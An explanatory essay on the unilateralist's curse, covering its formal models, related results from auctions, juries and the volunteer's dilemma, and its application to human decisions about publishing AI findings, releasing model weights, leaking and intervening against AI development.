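# The unilateralist's curse and restraint in drastic solo actions on AI

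## What is the unilateralist's curse, and when does it arise?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful action too often when any one of its members can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces it with a hypothetical group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. They have to decide whether to publish their finding, which could help others prepare defences but could also help someone build a devastating biological weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

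The scientist who spoke need not have been selfish or unusually careless. Each member of the group judges whether publication would do more good than harm, and every judgment contains some error. Some members are too gloomy and others too hopeful. Since one person is enough to reveal the secret, the most hopeful member decides for everyone. The more people hold the secret, the greater the chance that at least one of them misjudges badly enough to publish something that should have stayed private. The same three researchers had already made this argument in a working paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). They propose a principle of conformity, under which each member becomes less ready to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias.

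The argument is about a way of deciding, so any particular unilateralist may have been right. The vaccine story ends before anyone learns whether publication did more harm than good. If the finding was worth publishing, it was fortunate that so many people could publish it, because a few over-cautious colleagues could not hold it back. The damage comes from actions that are harmful on balance, and the members of the group cannot tell beforehand which actions those are.

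The unilateralist's curse closely resembles the winner's curse, which economists know from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that each bidder has a private, partial estimate of what the item is worth and the most optimistic bidder wins, so the winner may well have paid too much. But a bidder wants a bargain for herself and bears the loss if she overpays, whereas the scientist at the conference was trying to do what was best for everybody, and everybody bears the consequences.

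### What the curse depends on

In its pure form the curse needs five conditions:

- Several people, organisations or states are able to take the action.
- Any one of them can bring the result about, whatever the others think.
- The result is equally good or bad whoever brings it about.
- Their judgements of its value contain errors, and these errors are at least partly independent of one another.
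- All of them are trying to serve the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist situation" for a case in which each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome regardless of what the others do. Real cases seldom meet every condition perfectly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant experiences, accepts cases that come close enough. How much a shortfall matters depends on the condition.

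A single possible actor will sometimes do something harmful and sometimes pass up something good. Each additional actor makes it more likely that someone will do the harmful thing and less likely that everyone will pass up the good one. This happens even when the actors do not know about each other. A scientist can be in a unilateralist situation without knowing who else has made the same discovery.

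The curse can arise even when no one can act alone. The essay on digital minds imagines a group of advocates in which any two members, but no single member, could start a movement for AI rights. Most of them correctly judge that starting one now would set back their shared cause, but two disagree and start it. The bias towards action has the same source as when one advocate is enough, but it is weaker. When a project needs everyone's participation, a single refusal stops it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and illustrate it with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the underworld if every object in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. In such cases the most pessimistic judge decides for the group, so the group acts too little rather than too much.

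The outcome often depends on who acts. The essay argues that this tends to make the curse more damaging, because the actors who misjudge most often are also the most likely to go ahead when they should not and to carry the plan out badly. But an organisation with a real advantage in carrying out a plan might be right to go ahead even where its peers were right to hold back. In that case, their restraint is weaker evidence that it has made a mistake.

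Independent errors matter because they give each new actor another chance of making a mistake. If ten scientists read the same flawed report and draw the same conclusion, they will all publish or all keep quiet, and the tenth adds almost nothing to the risk. In a note to their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are likely to have overlapping information, different starting assumptions and no firm idea of how many others could act, and that a model including all of this would be far more complex. Overlapping information reduces the risk added by each extra actor, but it doesn't make the group's judgment more accurate, because everyone may share the same mistake.

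The 2013 paper defines the common good broadly, as depending partly on everyone's wellbeing and perhaps also on how that wellbeing is distributed or on things that have value in themselves. When actors pursue their own interests instead, the paper distinguishes two ways they can make the wrong decision for society. The action may benefit them and hurt others, or they may overestimate their own gain. Only the overestimate resembles the curse. Shared goals also matter for the remedies, as the essay on digital minds points out. A scientist who wants to protect the public has a reason to reconsider when her colleagues think publication harmful, but someone who wants to sell the virus does not.

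Informal accounts often leave out another assumption, that the group's members are naive actors, who act whenever their own estimate of the action's value is positive and infer nothing from others holding back. *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the original result depends on this assumption and that fully rational members would behave differently. Real people seem to behave fairly similarly to naive actors. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments on people who shared a goal but had different information. Participants included elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. People usually acted alone too often. Some held back because they were reluctant to carry sole responsibility for a bad result, particularly when few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. The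 professionals responded to scenarios and only laypeople played games for stakes, so the experiments are better evidence of how experts reason than of what they would do with a real discovery.

The curse does not require an irreversible action, although most discussions of it concern actions that nobody can undo. Irreversibility makes the problem worse, because a group can usually still act after wrongly waiting but cannot take back a secret once it is out. When an action can be undone, the problem persists in a milder form, according to Bostrom and colleagues: people waste resources on reversing it, the harm may occur before anyone notices, and the two sides may waste effort by repeatedly doing and undoing it. The size of the harm matters as well. Another of the paper's examples is a sports player who tells the coach about the coach's surprise birthday party, which is irreversible but not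 very important. When the possible harm is small and easy to repair, the benefits of letting people act without asking can outweigh the risks.

### How it differs from races, free-riding and recklessness

A race for private advantage between AI companies or states differs from the unilateralist's curse. Competitors in a race may all believe that everyone would be better off if everyone slowed down, and still speed up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development as a situation in which restraint by all would be better for every participant than acceleration by all, yet competition tempts each of them to defect. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state chooses its best response to a rival's policy by comparing its expected gains from the race with the potential harm from a superintelligent AI that does not share human aims.

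One way to tell the unilateralist's curse from a race is to imagine correcting everyone's factual mistakes. The scientists would then all see whether publication was harmful, and if it was, none of them would publish. Competitors in a race could agree on all the facts and still race, because each would still prefer winning to losing. Racers therefore need an enforceable agreement or different incentives, while the scientists might need only to compare their assessments and accept the result.

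Free-riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it, as when a country relies on its neighbours to cut emissions. It leads to too little action, whereas the unilateralist's curse leads to too much. The person who acts may sacrifice a great deal for what they believe is everyone's benefit. That willingness is valuable in other settings. The essay on digital minds notes that opportunities to act alone can do more good than harm when the actor bears the burden and everybody shares the gains.

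Recklessness, finally, is a fault in an individual who ignores a risk or cares little about it. The curse can arise even among careful people whose errors are as often too pessimistic as too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat optimism bias as a separate problem, since an over-optimistic person might well take a very harmful action even with no group around them. The two problems can add up, because people tend to overrate their own ideas, which makes the most optimistic member of a group even more optimistic. Motives can also mix. The head of a company may stand to profit from a product and also sincerely believe that it will benefit the world, and may then be both a competitor in a race and the most optimistic judge in a group.

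### Where it arises in AI

Armstrong accepts the argument and asks how often it matters in practice. He thinks existing institutions already keep the curse in check in many fields. In one of the 2016 paper's examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and nineteen decide against it but the twentieth goes ahead. Armstrong finds it very unlikely that a single city would begin such a project over the objections of the rest of the world, because international bodies and norms that grew up around other disputes would draw the parties into negotiation. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs who back ideas most people consider worthless are usually wrong, but a market economy still gains from having many of them.

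He argued that the curse deserves most attention where no such protection exists, as with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. He gave future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model responds, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run and modify the model.

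Four kinds of action in this field can put people in a unilateralist situation. One is publishing a finding, which most resembles the vaccine case. Suppose several research groups each discover a simple way to strip the safety training from a widely used model. If one group publishes, developers can start to repair the flaw, but anyone who wants to misuse the model also learns the method. Such a finding is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The groups cannot freely consult one another about whether to publish, because doing so could itself reveal the finding.

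Releasing a model can have the same structure. Developers can keep a model for internal use, let customers reach it through the company's servers, or make it an "open-weight" model by publishing the weights for anyone to download (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that published weights remain accessible permanently, that users can readily remove the safeguards, and that misuse is harder to monitor than when customers go through the company. If five companies have each trained a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, and four keep the weights private but the fifth publishes, anyone can download such a model. Several developers could realistically have such models at about the same time. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model came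 within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on practical know-how relevant to biological threats, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. These comparisons also matter for later release decisions, because a further release adds less danger once an equally capable model is public.

An employee who discloses confidential information decides for a whole group of insiders. For example, someone at a frontier AI company might believe that internal test results reveal a serious danger to the public and send them to a newspaper. Hundreds of colleagues may have seen the same results and said nothing. Their silence is ambiguous, since some may have judged that disclosure would do harm and others may have feared for their jobs. The newspaper then faces a similar choice. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the more journalists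 have access to sensitive information, the more likely one outlet is to publish it.

Intervening to stop development is the most drastic of the four. An engineer might sabotage a training run, or one government might disable another country's data centre, because they believe the system being built endangers everyone. Any one actor with the means can do this, no matter how many others have decided against it. A company that only halts its own work can't stop development alone, because its rivals can continue.

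## How much does each extra actor raise the risk?

Bostrom and colleagues answer this with a simple model. N people can each take the same action, whose true value to the world is V*. Each person's estimate of that value is V* plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x.

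Suppose the action is harmful, so V* is negative. A person takes it only if their error is larger than −V*, which is just enough to lift the estimate above zero. They hold back with probability F(−V*). Independent probabilities multiply, so all N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

1 − F(−V*)^N

The paper's examples use errors that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. If V* = −1, the action's harm is therefore about the size of a typical error in judging its value. F(1) is 0.841, so a single person takes the action 15.9% of the time.

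| Number of possible actors | Chance that someone takes a harmful action (V* = −1) | Chance that everyone passes up a good one (V* = +1) | Average excess of the highest estimate over the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.01% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | under 0.01% | 1.87 |

The paper says that the risk passes 50% with four actors, but the exact figure is just under that. Each extra actor adds less risk than the one before, because an extra actor changes the outcome only when all the others hold back. The second actor adds 13.3 percentage points, the fifth adds 7.9 and the twentieth adds 0.6. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk approaches 100% as the number of actors grows, unless the action is so harmful that no possible error could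 make it look good.

The risk also depends on how bad the action is compared with the size of the errors. If V* = −3, at least one of twenty people takes the action only 2.7% of the time. Slightly harmful actions almost always happen but do little harm. For five actors, the average loss is greatest when V* is close to −1, where the harm is about as large as the typical error.

### The highest estimate and the average estimate

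The winner's curse in auctions comes from the same arithmetic. Thaler (1988) credits three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, with first discussing it in 1971. The company had won everything it bid for at one sale of drilling leases, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted the engineers to prevent a repeat (AAPG Explorer, *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*). They argued that a company's estimates can be right on average across all tracts and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this with a more general mathematical model.

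The winner can overpay even when bidders are too pessimistic on average. In 1983 Bazerman and Samuelson asked business students to value and bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. The average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, according to Futility Closet's *The Winner's Curse* (2015). Pessimism also reduces the unilateralist's curse without removing it. If everyone in the model underrated the action by one extra unit, a single actor would take the harmful action 2.3% of the time, and at least one of ten actors would take it 20.6% of the time.

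The French mathematician Condorcet showed in his 1785 jury theorem that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. In the example above, each person correctly sees that the action is harmful 84.1% of the time. A majority of five would approve the action only 3.1% of the time, but if any one of them can act alone, someone takes it 57.8% of the time.

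Bostrom and colleagues contrast the average estimate with the highest one. With twenty people, the typical error of the average falls to 0.22, but the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 1.87 on average. The extra people bring more information about the action, but a group in which anyone can act makes poor use of it.

### When one approval is enough

Economists encountered the same problem when studying how organisations choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compares two arrangements of two fallible evaluators. Either evaluator can approve a project in a "polyarchy", which resembles a market, while both must approve it in a "hierarchy", which resembles a bureaucracy.

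If each evaluator approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the evaluators disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, and does better only if projects with mixed reviews are worth having on average.

Whether it is better to let either person act alone depends heavily on the stakes. With the error rates in the table, evaluators are as likely to disagree about a good action as about a bad one. If the harm from a bad action is ten times the benefit of a good one, letting either person act is better only when good actions outnumber bad ones by more than ten to one.

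Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to groups of any size and asked how many evaluators an organisation should have. Suppose evaluation costs nothing, the error rates are those in the table, and good and bad actions are equally common and equally large. The average result is then the same with one or two possible actors, and gets worse with each further actor. If the gains are ten times the losses, three actors are best. If the losses are ten times the gains, it is best if nobody can act.

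These results assume that each evaluator's standards are fixed. In their earlier paper, Sah and Stiglitz also let evaluators choose how promising a project must look before they approve it. Members of a polyarchy chose a stricter standard than members of a hierarchy, because nobody would recheck their approvals and some of the projects reaching them had already been rejected elsewhere. In one worked example, this adjustment made the polyarchy more profitable when good projects were in the minority, even though a worse mix of projects had counted against it when standards were fixed. The harm from letting people act alone therefore depends on whether they adjust their standards to account for it.

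### How much more cautious each actor should be

In the 2016 model, an actor can calculate the right adjustment. Her choice changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so she should work out what the action is worth given her own estimate and the fact that everyone else's was too low for them to act.

For the calculation, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of the actions people face also follow a standard normal distribution, so good and bad actions are equally common and extreme ones are rare. Someone who sees an estimate of x should then expect a true value of only x/2, because a high estimate is partly due to favourable error. This doesn't change a single actor's decision, since x/2 is positive whenever x is.

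With two actors, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54. If both use the same threshold T, the best T is the point at which someone whose estimate is exactly T expects neither to gain nor to lose by acting. Her own evidence suggests a value of T/2, but the other person's restraint shows that his estimate was below T, which lowers the expected value. At T = 0.54, her evidence contributes +0.27 and his restraint contributes −0.27, so they cancel out. The best threshold rises to 1 with four actors and about 1.5 with ten.

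The same threshold gives the group the highest average payoff. For each possible value V, the payoff is V multiplied by the chance that someone acts, and the average weights each V by how common it is. If P(V) is the density of the standard normal distribution, the best T maximises:

∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

With four actors and a threshold of 1, the chance that someone takes the harmful action with V* = −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. However, the chance that all four pass up the good action with V* = +1 rises from almost zero to 6.3%. Averaged over all the actions they might face, four naive actors gain 0.23 units per decision, one person deciding alone gains 0.28, and four actors who use the threshold gain 0.33.

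The figures of 0.54 and 1 should not be applied directly to real decisions, because they assume that everyone knows how values and errors are distributed, how many others could act, that the errors are independent, and that the others use the same threshold. If one of two actors is naive, the other should raise her threshold from 0.54 to about 0.84, because a naive actor holds back only when he sees a negative value. If the typical action in some field has a value of −1 rather than zero, even a lone actor should wait for an estimate above 1. Under the paper's assumptions, no single actor can improve the expected result by departing from the best shared rule. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves this for identical actors who cannot communicate.

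The problem is harder when each person has cruder evidence. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each person sees only a green or a red light, and that the light is right 75% of the time. If several people can act, each should sometimes ignore a green light. With five people and equal stakes, the best they can do without communicating is to act on a green light about 43% of the time. That is much better than always acting on it, but worse than leaving the decision to just one of them.

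Bidders in experiments often fail to make this kind of adjustment. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theory with experiments by Holt and Sherman, in which a buyer makes an offer to a seller who knows what the item is worth. In one version, a buyer who took account of what the seller's acceptance revealed would have offered about 3, but the average offer was 3.78. In another version, the same oversight should make buyers offer too little, and the average offer was 0.74 when the best offer was about 1, so general optimism would not explain both errors.

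Bidders also seem to adjust badly to the number of rivals. In experiments described in Oil & Gas Journal's *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, bids rose with the number of bidders, contrary to the theory, and the winner's curse reappeared with six or seven bidders. People can also overcorrect. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) show in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that fear of the curse can stop companies from bidding for oil leases at all, preventing worthwhile sales.

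### Shared errors, unknown numbers and unequal skill

The table assumes independent errors. If everyone made exactly the same error, the risk would stay at 15.9% however many people could act. Most real groups fall in between. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, the risk is about 54% with ten actors instead of 82.2%, and about 65% with twenty instead of 96.8%. The risk still approaches 100% as the group grows, but much more slowly.

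Shared errors also weaken the case for deferring to a large group. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives the example of a population in which everyone sees a weak signal of their own and the decision of the same hundred members, called the Senate. The chance that the Senate is wrong does not depend on the size of the population, so adding people does not drive the chance of a collective mistake to zero. Similarly, if several AI companies relied on the same flawed test for dangerous capabilities, their agreement that a model is safe or unsafe to release would be worth little more than one company's opinion.

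When people don't know how many others could act, using the average number overstates the risk, because the first few actors add the most to it. If two and twenty possible actors are equally likely, the chance that someone takes the action with V* = −1 is 63%. Using the average, eleven actors, would give 85%.

If nobody has acted yet, it could mean that there are few actors, or that many people have considered the action and found it clearly harmful. Two people would both hold back from this action 70.8% of the time, while twenty would all hold back only 3.2% of the time, so inaction suggests a small group if nothing else explains it. A small group is a reason to worry less about the curse, but widespread rejection of the action is a strong reason not to take it. A scientist who knows only that a discovery has remained secret can't easily tell which explanation is true.

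Differences in skill matter more than the average level of skill would suggest. If four careful actors each have a typical error of half a unit, there is an 8.8% chance that at least one of them will take an action with V* = −1. Adding a fifth actor whose typical error is two units raises the risk to 36.9%, and the fifth is among those who act in more than four-fifths of the cases in which anyone does. A majority vote can still work well with a few poor judges because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, the jury theorem holds if members are right more than half the time on average. When anyone can act alone, the careful members can do little about the careless one. Even if all four promised never to act, the risk would fall only to 30.9%.

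## Do people who know about the curse escape it?

Someone who understands the unilateralist's curse has a reason to distrust her own judgment even when she can't find out what anyone else thinks. The reasoning comes from research on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote guilty, since any other vote to acquit would already block the conviction. She should therefore vote as though all the others had voted guilty. Because that would be strong evidence against the defendant, she may do best to vote guilty even if she privately leans towards innocence. When jurors reason this way, a jury that must be unanimous can frequently convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

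A unanimous jury is a case of spoiling, since one vote to acquit stops a conviction. The LessWrong post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies the argument in reverse to scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, where one decision to publish is enough. Suppose there are 15 scientists, and each initially thinks publication is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each then receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right 75% of the time. Their errors are independent, they all want the best result for everyone, and a harmful publication does as much damage as a beneficial one does good.

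### Why neither simple plan works

Suppose all 15 plan to publish if their own signal is favourable and to stay silent otherwise. A scientist with a favourable signal should consider the case in which the other 14 stay silent, because her choice matters only then. Their silence means that all 14 received unfavourable signals. Her signal triples the odds that publication is beneficial, and each of theirs divides the odds by three. That leaves a chance of about one in 1.6 million, so she should stay silent.

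More generally, if n people receive signals that are right with probability p, the chance that publication is beneficial in the decisive case is:

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

If three people each plan to act on their own signal about whether an action is good, one person's decision to act matters only when the other two hold back because their signals are unfavourable. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand and each signal is 75% accurate, the chance that it is good is then 25%. With two people, the opposing signals cancel out and leave an even chance, so neither person would gain by changing her plan. With three or more people, acting on one's own signal is no longer an equilibrium (a set of plans in which nobody expects a better result from changing her own plan alone).

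"Never publish" is not an equilibrium either. If the other 14 would stay silent whatever their signals, their silence carries no information. A scientist with a favourable signal then has only her own evidence, which makes publication 75% likely to be beneficial, so she should publish.

The solution lies in between. Scientists with unfavourable signals stay silent, and those with favourable signals publish with some probability a. Each of the others then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75a if publication is beneficial and 1 − 0.25a if it is harmful. At equilibrium, the silence of all 14 must be exactly three times as likely when publication is harmful, so that it cancels out one favourable signal:

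((1 − 0.25a) / (1 − 0.75a))^14 = 3

This gives a = 14.5%, so a scientist with a favourable signal should publish about one time in seven. The same calculation for five people gives 43%, the figure in Bostrom and colleagues' example of the green and red lights.

| How the 15 scientists decide | Harmful finding published | Beneficial finding withheld | Average chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
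| Each acts on her own signal | 98.7% | almost 0 | 49.3% |
| Each publishes 14.5% of the time on a favourable signal | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The equilibrium removes more than half of the harmful publications, but fifteen careful people who cannot talk to one another still do worse than any one of them would do alone. They also still publish too often, about 62% of the time, although only half of such findings are worth publishing.

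Adding more careful people barely changes the risk of harm. It is 43.8% with two people and falls towards 42.3% in very large groups, because each person publishes less often as the group grows. The chance of withholding a beneficial finding rises from 6.3% with two people towards 19.2%. For equal stakes, the limits are:

Harmful finding published: 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1−p)/(2p−1))

Beneficial finding withheld: ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p−1))

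The quality of the evidence matters much more than the size of the group. If signals are right 90% of the time, the limits fall to 24% and 8%, and if they are right only 60% of the time, the limits rise to 56% and 30%. The stakes also matter. If a harmful publication does twice as much damage as a beneficial one does good, a group of 15 people whose signals are right 75% of the time publishes a harmful finding 19% of the time and withholds a beneficial one 52% of the time. If the damage is more than three times the benefit, even a lone scientist with a 75% chance of being right is not justified in publishing, so everyone stays silent.

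### What the argument corrects

The argument corrects popular accounts that leave out the assumption of naive actors. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, includes the condition that the altruists act on their own private judgment, but readers can easily miss its importance. Without that condition, the risk need not approach 100%, and in some cases it falls as more people become able to act.

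Bostrom and colleagues had already accepted most of this when they worked out how much more cautious each actor should be. They compare the adjustment to "bid shading" in auctions, where a rational bidder offers what the item would be worth given that her bid wins. The post therefore corrects the popular version of the curse, not the original mathematics. Its author thinks Bostrom and colleagues conceded too much when they wrote that such reasoning lifts the curse, because rational people can still make many mistakes.

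The remaining disagreement is about whether real people could reason like this. Bostrom and colleagues doubt it for several reasons. People have limited powers of calculation, and they rarely have a number for the value of a real decision that they can compare and adjust. A wrong guess about the number of possible actors can also increase the risk of harm. Suppose all 15 scientists believe that there are only five of them. Each would publish 43% of the time after a favourable signal, and the chance of a harmful publication would rise from 43% to 82%.

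Bostrom and colleagues are also wary of assuming common priors, that is, that everyone starts with the same beliefs before seeing any evidence. They raise this about Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with common priors cannot disagree once each knows what the others conclude, knows that the others know it, and so on. The post's reply is that different starting beliefs would not fully restore the original result, especially when signals are accurate.

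The strength of this reply depends on the size of the group. A scientist might start with odds of nine to one that publication is beneficial, while her colleagues start from even odds and follow their own signals. In a group of three, she would still be 75% confident after allowing for two silent colleagues and could reasonably publish. In a group of 15, she would need starting odds of more than 1.6 million to one to publish reasonably. Her colleagues' silence would be much weaker evidence against publishing if they feared blame or shared the same errors.

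The assumption that everyone plays the same equilibrium is harder to defend, because the game has several. In one, a particular scientist follows her signal and the others always stay silent. In another, everyone publishes regardless of the evidence, and nobody can do better by changing only her own choice because the finding will come out anyway. A scientist can't work out by careful reasoning which of these her colleagues have in mind, and if they can't communicate, they can't agree on one.

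Nobody has a reason to stick to the mixed equilibrium, either. Armstrong proved that when the best shared plan relies on chance, one person can change how often she acts without changing the expected result. If one scientist always publishes on a favourable signal while the other 14 still do so 14.5% of the time, the group publishes more of the harmful findings (55%) and withholds fewer of the beneficial ones (5%), but the average chance of a mistake stays at 30.2%. If a second scientist also starts always publishing on a favourable signal, that chance rises to 33.3%. Each person can therefore truthfully tell herself that departing from the plan alone does no damage on average, even though several departures together do.

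Some of this awkwardness comes from giving everyone signals of equal strength. When some people have much stronger evidence than others, as in the main model of the 2016 paper, each can follow a stricter threshold and nobody has to toss a coin. That is why careful actors in that model do better than one person deciding alone. But the underlying difficulty remains, because each person's best threshold still depends on what she expects the others to do.

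The problem doesn't necessarily disappear when people act one after another. A latecomer can see that nobody has published yet, but a scientist who considers the decisive case already takes that silence into account. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites Dekel and Piccione (2000), who showed that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions also hold when jurors vote in sequence.

### How jurors and bidders behave

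Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the jury argument in a laboratory. They put people in groups of three or six, gave each person a private clue to which of two states was true, and asked the group to choose by vote. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity. Some groups could also confer before voting. If clues are right 75% of the time, the theory implies that, under unanimity, about 30% of people whose clue suggests innocence will vote guilty in a group of three, and about 64% in a group of six.

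Many participants voted against their own clue under the unanimity rule, roughly as the theory predicts. This counts against the view that people simply act on what they privately believe. The group results fitted the theory less well. It implies that unanimity produces more wrongful convictions than majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer.

One likely reason is that people make occasional mistakes. Under majority rule the other votes usually outweigh one careless vote, but under unanimity a single careless vote to acquit is enough for an acquittal. Similarly, the scientists could publish too often as a group even if most of them reasoned well, because one who reasons badly can publish alone.

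The auction experiments, and those of Lewis and colleagues on the curse itself, give less reason for confidence, since participants often did not become cautious enough. Oil companies did much better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied the US government's sales of offshore drilling leases between 1954 and 1970. Their sample covers 1,260 tracts in areas where nobody had yet drilled. Companies could commission seismic surveys before bidding but could not drill test wells, so they had equally good information and often interpreted it differently. They compared the bids with what the tracts eventually produced, concentrating on the 12 companies and partnerships that bid most often.

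In 1982 dollars, the average winning bid was $6.2 million and the average tract returned $10.5 million after royalties and costs, which left $4.3 million before the cost of preparing bids. This figure probably overstates somewhat how well the companies bid, because oil prices rose in the 1970s more than bidders could have expected. Comparing tracts is more informative, because companies that ignored the winner's curse should have earned much less where they had many rivals. Hendricks and colleagues found that average earnings were essentially the same on tracts with more than six potential large bidders as on tracts with six or fewer.

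The companies still faced the curse. Among the less contested tracts, those won with a bid of $1 million were worth about $2 million less on average than all those that received a bid of that size. Companies allowed for this by bidding well below what they thought a tract was worth, and the data ruled out a model in which they ignored what winning revealed about a tract's value. The researchers found some overbidding on the less contested tracts, but they attributed it to companies overestimating the tracts' value, which can happen even when bidders correct properly for the curse.

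The sample ends in December 1970, the year before the engineers at Atlantic Richfield published their account of the winner's curse. Companies therefore seem to have adjusted to the problem before anyone had described it in print, which suggests that something other than knowing the theory protected them. They had specialist staff, bid on many tracts with their own money, and had five years to explore each lease they won. A scientist with a dangerous discovery, by contrast, may have to decide whether to publish such a finding only once in her life. If she publishes and nothing terrible happens for ten years, she still won't know whether she judged well or was lucky.

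## When do too few people act instead of too many?

Too few people may act when one person must give something up for everyone to benefit and each hopes that another will. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann put in its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) introduce it in *Let Me, or Let George?* with the example of a driver on a busy road who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to report it. Every driver would agree that the authorities should know, and one phone call is enough, but each can expect somebody else to call, so the signal may stay broken.

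In his game, n people decide at the same time whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone gains b. Each volunteer loses c, which is less than b, so a person on her own would always volunteer. In a group, volunteering is worthwhile only if nobody else does it.

Suppose that each person volunteers with probability p. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who holds back gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 people volunteers. People will mix the two choices only if both are worth the same:

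b − c = b · [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, which gives two results:

Chance that a given person volunteers: 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Chance that nobody volunteers: (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, larger groups fail more often:

| Number of people | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
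| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

In this equilibrium, nobody benefits from having other people around. Each person's expected payoff is b − c whatever the size of the group, the same as if she volunteered for certain. If ten people each volunteered 34% of the time, nobody would act in only 1.7% of cases, and the average payoff would rise from 0.75b to 0.90b. But if the other nine volunteered that often, each person would do better by not volunteering. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can talk freely, which would let them agree on one volunteer.

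### How bystanders behave

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students discuss their personal problems over an intercom from separate rooms. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker began to have what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Only the victim's microphone was on, so a student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The main comparison involved 52 women, some of whom believed that they alone could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four more people could.

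By the end of the seizure, 85% of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned too. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané believed they were still trying to decide whether to help.

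The victim's chance of getting help differs from each listener's chance of helping, because any of the listeners could help. Darley and Latané calculate the victim's chance as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that each listener helps and n is the number of listeners. Applied to their figures, the formula gives an 85% chance of help by the end of the seizure with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. But help would have come more slowly in the larger group. Within 45 seconds, the victim would have had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and no chance from a group of five.

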